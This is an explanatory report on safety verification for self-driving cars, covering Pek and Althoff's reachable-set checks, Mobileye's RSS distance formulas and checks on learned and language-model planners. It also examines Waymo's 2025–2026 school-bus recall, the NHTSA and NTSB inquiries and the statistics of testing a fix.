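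In another recording, a man looking at his phone walks along the pavement and suddenly crosses the road. The method assumes that pedestrians follow a rule against crossing in front of passing cars, so Pek switched off that rule for this man at the start of the test, and the car slowed in time. This limits what the test shows, because Pek had already decided that this pedestrian might break the rule. Pek proposes that a separate prediction module could make such decisions, but the proof would then depend on the module's forecasts, which computing reachable sets was meant to avoid.

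### How often the check would intervene

A safety check that brakes constantly is useless, so Pek measured how often this one would reject ordinary driving. A person drove the BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon traffic in March 2019. The researchers later ran the check on the recordings. They used the driver's behaviour at each moment, continued for six seconds, as the intended path.

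In the drive with the most rejections, 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed (98.36%) and 101 failed. The researchers examined the failures by hand:

| Reason for failure | Number of checks | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty in the sensor data | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | False alarm |
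| Optimisation program failed to find a path | 14 | False alarm |
| Vehicle left the mapped road to park | 7 | False alarm |

More than half of the failures were therefore false alarms. With nearly five checks a second, the 101 failures add up to about 21 seconds of a 21-minute drive, but they could be a few long interventions or dozens of short ones. Pek and Althoff say that passengers would not immediately notice even the longest unjustified intervention, in which the car would have slowed from 13.6 to 8.9 metres per second in 1.75 seconds. But that is an average deceleration of 2.7 metres per second squared, which passengers would surely feel and the driver behind would have to react to.

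Some of these failures look easy to prevent. A planner that kept a safe distance would avoid the 26 cases of following too closely, and adding right-of-way rules should remove most of the false alarms. Still, a self-driving car would make different mistakes from a human driver, and the recording cannot show what would have happened after each intervention.

Pek also tested how safe and comfortable people felt in a driving simulator, where 31 participants steered while an adaptive cruise control system set the speed. They felt significantly safer with the check in four of five scenarios and more comfortable in three. But only the checked version received information about vehicles cutting in, and that alone could explain the higher ratings.

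### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye took a simpler approach in 2017 with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and for what a car must do when a distance becomes too small. For one car following another, the minimum gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time, then brakes at b or more. The front car may brake at up to B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

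Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels 10.4 metres while it responds and 57.8 metres while it brakes, and the front car travels 25 metres before it stops. The minimum gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres. If the gap becomes smaller, the rear car must brake. Other formulas cover sideways distances.

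Pek and Althoff use a similar formula to decide whether a fail-safe path may end behind another car. They assume that the rear car does not accelerate while it responds, which reduces the gap in this example to 35 metres.

The choice of limits matters much more than this difference. If the rear car in the RSS example can be relied on to brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the minimum gap falls from 43 metres to 14. At this speed, 43 metres is more than two seconds, and in busy traffic other drivers will keep moving into the gap. A gap of 14 metres is 0.7 seconds, which is too short if the rear car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road.

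Baidu announced in 2018 that it would add RSS to Apollo. The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that models like RSS must make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake, but developers choose the values themselves.

Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other people following common-sense rules, which they may not do. This is fair, but their own method similarly relies on other people following traffic rules. They also say that RSS lacks a formal specification that software could use to verify a path while the car is driving. This distinction is more useful, because their method checks a complete path against all the places where others could be, whereas RSS mainly checks distances and prescribes a response.

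### What the proof assumes

The proof covers only road users that the software has detected. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect everyone who enters their field of view. If perception misses a pedestrian, as Apollo's did on the track at GoMentum, the software computes no reachable set for her and may approve a path that would hit her.

Koschi and Althoff (2020) add "phantom" vehicles where real ones might be hidden, and compute reachable sets for these too. They tested this in real-world experiments with a BMW 7 Series. Pek's software also placed phantom road users at the edge of the sensors' range during the analysis of the commuter drive. The method accounts for a car hidden behind a lorry, but not for a pedestrian in plain view whom the detection network misses.

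Pek also argues that the method can compensate for poor sensor data ("garbage in, safety out"). This is true only if the software has an accurate estimate of how poor the data are. Pek describes using the standard deviation of each measurement as its uncertainty. If the software allows for one standard deviation in each direction and the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies outside the assumed range about a third of the time. A wider range would make the guarantee more reliable but also enlarge every reachable set.

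The limits on people's movements involve the same compromise. In the city tests, Pek assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared. Someone standing at the kerb would need 2.3 seconds to reach an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, though people often do it in a step or two. With a limit of 3 metres per second squared, the reachable set of anyone standing at the kerb would extend 1.5 metres into the road after one second, and the car would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement.

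This example also weakens one of the main arguments for the method, Pek's claim that if a collision occurs, the manufacturer can show that someone else broke a traffic rule. No traffic rule forbids a pedestrian to start walking quickly, so a collision with a pedestrian who did would show only that the assumed limit was wrong. Pek calls for policymakers and manufacturers to agree on the limits. That would settle who is responsible, but pedestrians could still exceed the limits.

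When someone breaks a rule, the software detects this and stops applying that rule to the person. The next reachable set is then larger, but Pek acknowledges that the existing fail-safe path may no longer be safe, and leaves ways of reducing the harm to future work.

Gentle braking also makes the car overcautious. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a more comfortable fail-safe path takes longer, so the software has to predict further ahead and the reachable sets grow. From 15 metres per second, stopping takes 7.5 seconds when braking at 2 metres per second squared and 3.75 seconds at 4. The researchers chose 4 as a compromise.

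Finally, the proof covers the mathematical method, not the program that carries it out. Pek notes that an ordinary programming error could still make the car unsafe, and that nobody had formally verified the prototype. The check is only a few thousand lines of code, so verifying it is far more realistic than verifying a large network. The check would still need reliable hardware, since the strictest level of ISO 26262 allows less than one failure in 100 million hours.

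### Checking learned planners

The method is most useful for planners that nobody can verify directly. Pek tested it in simulation on a network trained by reinforcement learning to change lanes on a three-lane motorway. Every 3.5 seconds, the network chose whether to stay in its lane or move left or right, and the software removed any choice it could not prove safe.

With the check on, the network had no collisions in ten drives of about eight minutes each. When Pek switched it off, the network crashed in nine of the ten, after an average of just over three minutes. The check might add less to a well-trained planner than this comparison suggests. The reward depended only on how close the car came to its desired speed, and unsafe choices were removed during training, so training did little to teach the network to avoid collisions. The result still shows that a network that drives dangerously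 on its own can drive safely with the check, at least where the simulator supplies the exact positions of the other cars.

A planner trained with a check on its planned paths may come to depend on that check. If perception then misses a car, the check and the planner may both fail to avoid it.

Newer work applies the same idea to other kinds of planner. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) divides driving into separate behaviours, each of which must supply a planned path and a fail-safe path. Software checks that the planned path is physically possible and obeys traffic rules, and that the fail-safe path avoids every place other road users could reach in the worst case. If a behaviour fails the check, the car can switch to a fallback.

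*SanDRA* (2025) checks the decisions of a large language model, such as a decision to follow the car ahead. Its software computes which states the self-driving car could reach under that decision, then removes any that could lead to a collision or would break the rule on following distance. It also keeps a fail-safe path ready. The software considers everything other vehicles could do when ruling out collisions, but only their most likely paths when checking traffic rules. If another driver does something unlikely, the car could therefore break a traffic rule even though the safety guarantee still holds.

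Such work is still a small part of research on formal methods. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 on robots of all kinds, including cars. Only 24 used checks while the robot was running, and 31 applied formal methods to a system with a learned component. The number of papers on learned components has risen since 2018 but never exceeded six in a year.

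End-to-end models are harder to check than Pek's claim about arbitrary planners suggests. The checking software needs an intended path and a list of road users, and some end-to-end models supply neither. A developer could take the list from the tracking part of a model such as UniAD, but if the model fails to detect a pedestrian, both the plan and the check will omit that pedestrian. Adding a second perception system, preferably with different sensors, would make it less likely that the pedestrian goes undetected by both systems. However, the developer would then have to build and test much of the modular stack that the end-to-end model was meant to replace.

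## Waymo's school-bus recall: testing a software fix on a deployed fleet

A car's path can avoid every other road user and still be illegal. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side), because children may be about to cross. From September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo updated its software in November, but the violations continued. This evidence comes from public roads and covers the whole driving system, including perception and the remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for guidance.

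### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo bases its decision to release software on a safety case, which Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The safety case's main claim is that the release carries no unreasonable risk. The evidence must cover hardware and software faults, poor driving, and hazards that arise in running the service. Engineers collect it in simulation, on closed tracks where they stage situations, and on public roads with a specialist behind the wheel.

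Part of the evidence comes from *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), in which Kusano, Beatty and colleagues compare Waymo's software with a model of an attentive human driver. The model, called NIEON, represents a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The researchers collect dangerous situations from human crash data, Waymo's driving and expert knowledge. They simulate each situation once with the software and once with the model, then compare collisions and the risk of serious injury.

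In an invented example, a van pulls out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13 metres per second. If the model driver takes 0.8 seconds to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car hits the van at about 7 metres per second. Waymo's software does better than the model driver if it stops in time or hits the van more slowly. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found that the model driver would have prevented 62.5% of them and Waymo's software 75%.

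This standard is demanding, since real drivers are often distracted, but it applies only to conflicts that other road users start. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus while the children are still on the pavement, there is no conflict to avoid. Software could therefore do very well in these tests and still drive past every stopped school bus. Waymo needs separate tests of whether its cars obey traffic rules, and the school-bus case raises doubts about those tests.

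### Why the cars drove on

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus when they made the mistake:

1. The car yields to a school bus with flashing lights.
2. The software predicts what the bus and the other road users intend to do.
3. From these predictions, it concludes that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
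4. The car drives on to get out of the way, although the bus still has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The function that clears the way for priority vehicles was already in the software. It began to cause this behaviour at school buses only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September.

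The first violation that Waymo traced to this cause took place on 22 September. On the same day, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car coming out of a side street, stopping beside a school bus and then driving around its front. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car passed close to children getting off and then passed the extended stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an inquiry on 17 October, based on one media report. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

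The Austin school district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. After the Atlanta incident, district staff reviewed recordings from the buses' stop-arm cameras and found that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed the buses illegally.

### A fix, a recall and more violations

On 30 October, a Waymo committee decided to issue a fix before the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, moving out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over waiting for a school bus.

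Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five occurred after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some cars did not receive the correction until 17 November, so these five violations are weak evidence that it did not work and better evidence that Waymo gave the assurance too early.

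The letter also demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. On 10 December it filed recall 25E084, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated their software, so nobody had to bring in a car.

By then the district had recorded another violation. A spokesman told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after the last car was updated. The count was 24 in mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* in School Transportation News.

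Five more violations in eight weeks is no good reason to think that the rate had fallen, since holidays took up about three of those weeks. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, five school weeks would bring 7.5 violations on average, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 24% of the time.

The recall may have described only one of several causes of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour it had corrected, while the district's letter listed 19 violations. Citations and violations are different counts, so the gap does not prove that there was another cause. But the district's head of transport said that some cars did not stop for the bus at all, whereas the recall concerns cars that yielded and then drove on.

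### The wrong answer from Michigan

One later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside met an oncoming school bus on a five-lane road in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

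Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. The video may have been unclear, or the agent may have had too little time. The passing drivers may also have made it look as if the bus was not loading.

The November correction could not have prevented this, because the car moved after a person told it there was no reason to wait, not to clear the way. To test for such errors, Waymo would have to include the staff, the video link and the wording of the question. As an invented example, if staff answered one question in 200 wrongly and the fleet sent 1,000 such questions a month, five cars would pass a bus each month even if the driving software never made a mistake. A safer design would let the car proceed after a "No" only if its cameras also detected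 no flashing lights, though a car that mistook a parked bus for a loading one could then block the road.

In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked when remote staff may let a car pass a stopped bus, and requested video of their part in every incident. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how self-driving companies use such staff.

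### What a fix has to pass

An engineer who corrects a fault like this has four things to do before and after releasing the new software. The recall report documents little of this work:

| Step | What it would involve here | What Waymo disclosed in the recall report |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Simulate a recorded encounter with the August software until the car drives on, then repeat it with the correction | Engineers identified the behaviour in October |
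| Vary it | Change the bus's position, the length of its stop and the traffic around it | "Successful validation", with no details |
| Check that nothing else got worse | Repeat encounters with ambulances, fire engines and public buses | Nothing specific |
| Watch the road afterwards | Count encounters and violations, and compare updated cars with the rest | Installation in stages, and 12 citations up to 14 November |

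Reproducing the failure also tests whether the change in prediction caused it. If the August software drives on in a simulated encounter but stays stopped when engineers restore only the old prediction method, the change was responsible. If it still drives on, they need to look for another cause.

The known incidents differ in the car's direction of approach. The car in Atlanta came from a side street, and the one in Austin came from the opposite direction. Combining four directions of approach, five stop lengths, three traffic patterns, and day or night gives 120 test scenarios, without adding a child or a second bus.

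The third step matters because the function at fault is useful. A car that never gives way while waiting for a school bus may block an ambulance. Methods for comparing two versions of a driving system, such as CoCoMagic, could search for situations in which the corrected software does worse than the old. NHTSA asked Waymo for all its relevant tests and simulations, including measures and results, so the agency may know far more about these steps than the public does.

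In early December, Waymo also spent four hours testing two cars around real school buses. The district lent it a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. School Transportation News does not report the results, but the district's head of transport said two or three more violations followed.

Such a test can easily miss a fault. If each car met a bus every five minutes, there would be 96 encounters. A fault that occurs in one encounter out of 100 would have a 38% chance of never appearing, and a fault that occurs in one out of 1,000 would have a 91% chance. The car park may also have lacked the conditions that triggered the behaviour, which occurred only when the software determined that the car was in another vehicle's way. Two cars and a bus would also not test the remote staff unless a car sent them a request for help.

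Monitoring the cars on the road is the only step that covers everything, but it is slow. Waymo installed the fix in stages over 12 days. At 1.5 violations a week, Austin would have had about 2.6 in that time. If half the cars had the fix on average and it did nothing, those cars would have caused about 1.3 of the violations, with a 27% chance of causing none. Waymo could get a faster answer by counting incidents in every city, including those without citations.

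Engineers also need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, because a drop in violations could mean that the software improved or only that the cars encountered fewer buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for this count for each car. By the same reasoning that gave 275 million miles for deaths, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would show, at 95% confidence, that the cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000.

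### The second inquiry

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had been corrected. The agency will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential in its published document.

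The correction could have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between then and the new query. If the two periods had the same number of incidents, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. The fleet also drove more miles in the second period. But Waymo had told the district to expect the correction to end the problem, and the later incidents show that it did not.

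Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the company will answer the agency's questions and supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

If Waymo's statement is complete, it is good evidence of progress. About 20 school weeks had passed since the end of March, allowing for the summer holiday. At one citation every four weeks, the chance of none in that time would be less than 1%. But citations depend on cameras. All 519 of Austin's school buses have them, while reports from Atlanta depended on bystanders, as the safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Waymo's first known violation did not lead to a citation.

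According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, a Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March while children were boarding. If the violations stopped after that, the cause was probably a later change in the software or the work of the remote staff, not the November 2025 correction.

### Closed freeways and flooded roads

Waymo's cars also handled another rare situation badly, construction zones on freeways. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed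 to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

The second cause resembles the one behind the school-bus violations. In both cases, the software gave a sensible reason to move more weight than a better reason not to. Testing each rule by itself would not reveal the problem. Testers have to create situations in which two rules conflict, and the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 1,225 with 50 rules.

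The April measures also show that a correction can be too specific to the known failures. Better information about planned closures helps a car stay off a closed ramp, but does not help much if the car fails to recognise cones in the next lane. Waymo filed the recall in June for 3,871 vehicles. This time it kept its cars off freeways from 19 May and began to return them on 25 June, after it had started installing new software that recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one.

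On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit and drove into it at reduced speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company reduced the ODD the same day, limiting driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent solution. The Austin school district had asked for the same kind of temporary restriction, and Waymo had refused.

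### A low crash rate and a repeated violation

Waymo defends itself mainly by citing its crash record, especially its claim of an 82% reduction in injury crashes. When it announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer also claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

People do not report every crash to the police, so the human benchmark includes an estimate of unreported crashes. In a comparison covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) raised the benchmark on the assumption that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. If the latest figure includes the same correction, removing it would lower the number of crashes expected of human drivers from about 1,025 to 700. Waymo's roughly 185 crashes would still be 73% fewer, so this assumption does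 not explain the gap.

The school-bus case also gives reason to doubt that miles driven with old software show a new release is safe. Koopman notes that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, the earlier miles did not predict them, and Waymo's own explanation confirms that the behaviour was new.

Koopman also estimates that Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do, but Waymo's chief safety officer says in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that its cars are safer around school buses than people are. The two may be measuring different things, since Koopman counts violations and none of Waymo's had led to a collision.

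Austin's figures allow a rough comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. The district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 195 in each school week. Waymo's 1.5 a week were about 0.8% of that total. The share of Waymo's cars in the traffic that met stopped buses is unknown. They broke this law at a lower rate than human drivers only if that share was above 0.8%. If it was 0.1%, they broke it at about eight times the human rate, which is close to Koopman's estimate.

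A fleet can pass school buses illegally and still have a low crash rate because most illegal passes hurt nobody. Suppose one pass in 1,000 injures a child. At 1.5 passes a week, Austin would have about 54 in a school year and a 5% chance of an injury. A fleet driving two million miles a week would have about 70 injury crashes a year at Waymo's reported rate. The violations would add less than 0.1% to that number, which is too little to notice in the crash statistics, so a company that watched only its crash rate wouldn't learn about the problem until a car hit a child.

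The low crash rate matters to the district's demand that Waymo stop driving at school hours. Waymo's figures imply that human-driven cars would have had about three more injury crashes per million miles. Moving 100,000 miles a week (an invented figure) to human-driven cars would then cause an extra injury crash about every three weeks, while the 1.5 illegal passes it prevented would injure a child about once in 18 school years. The comparison depends on Waymo's benchmark and on a guess about the danger of each pass, and it counts a passenger's bruise the same as a child being run over. Besides stopping or carrying on, Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the online services that track school buses to keep the cars away from them, as Koopman suggests.
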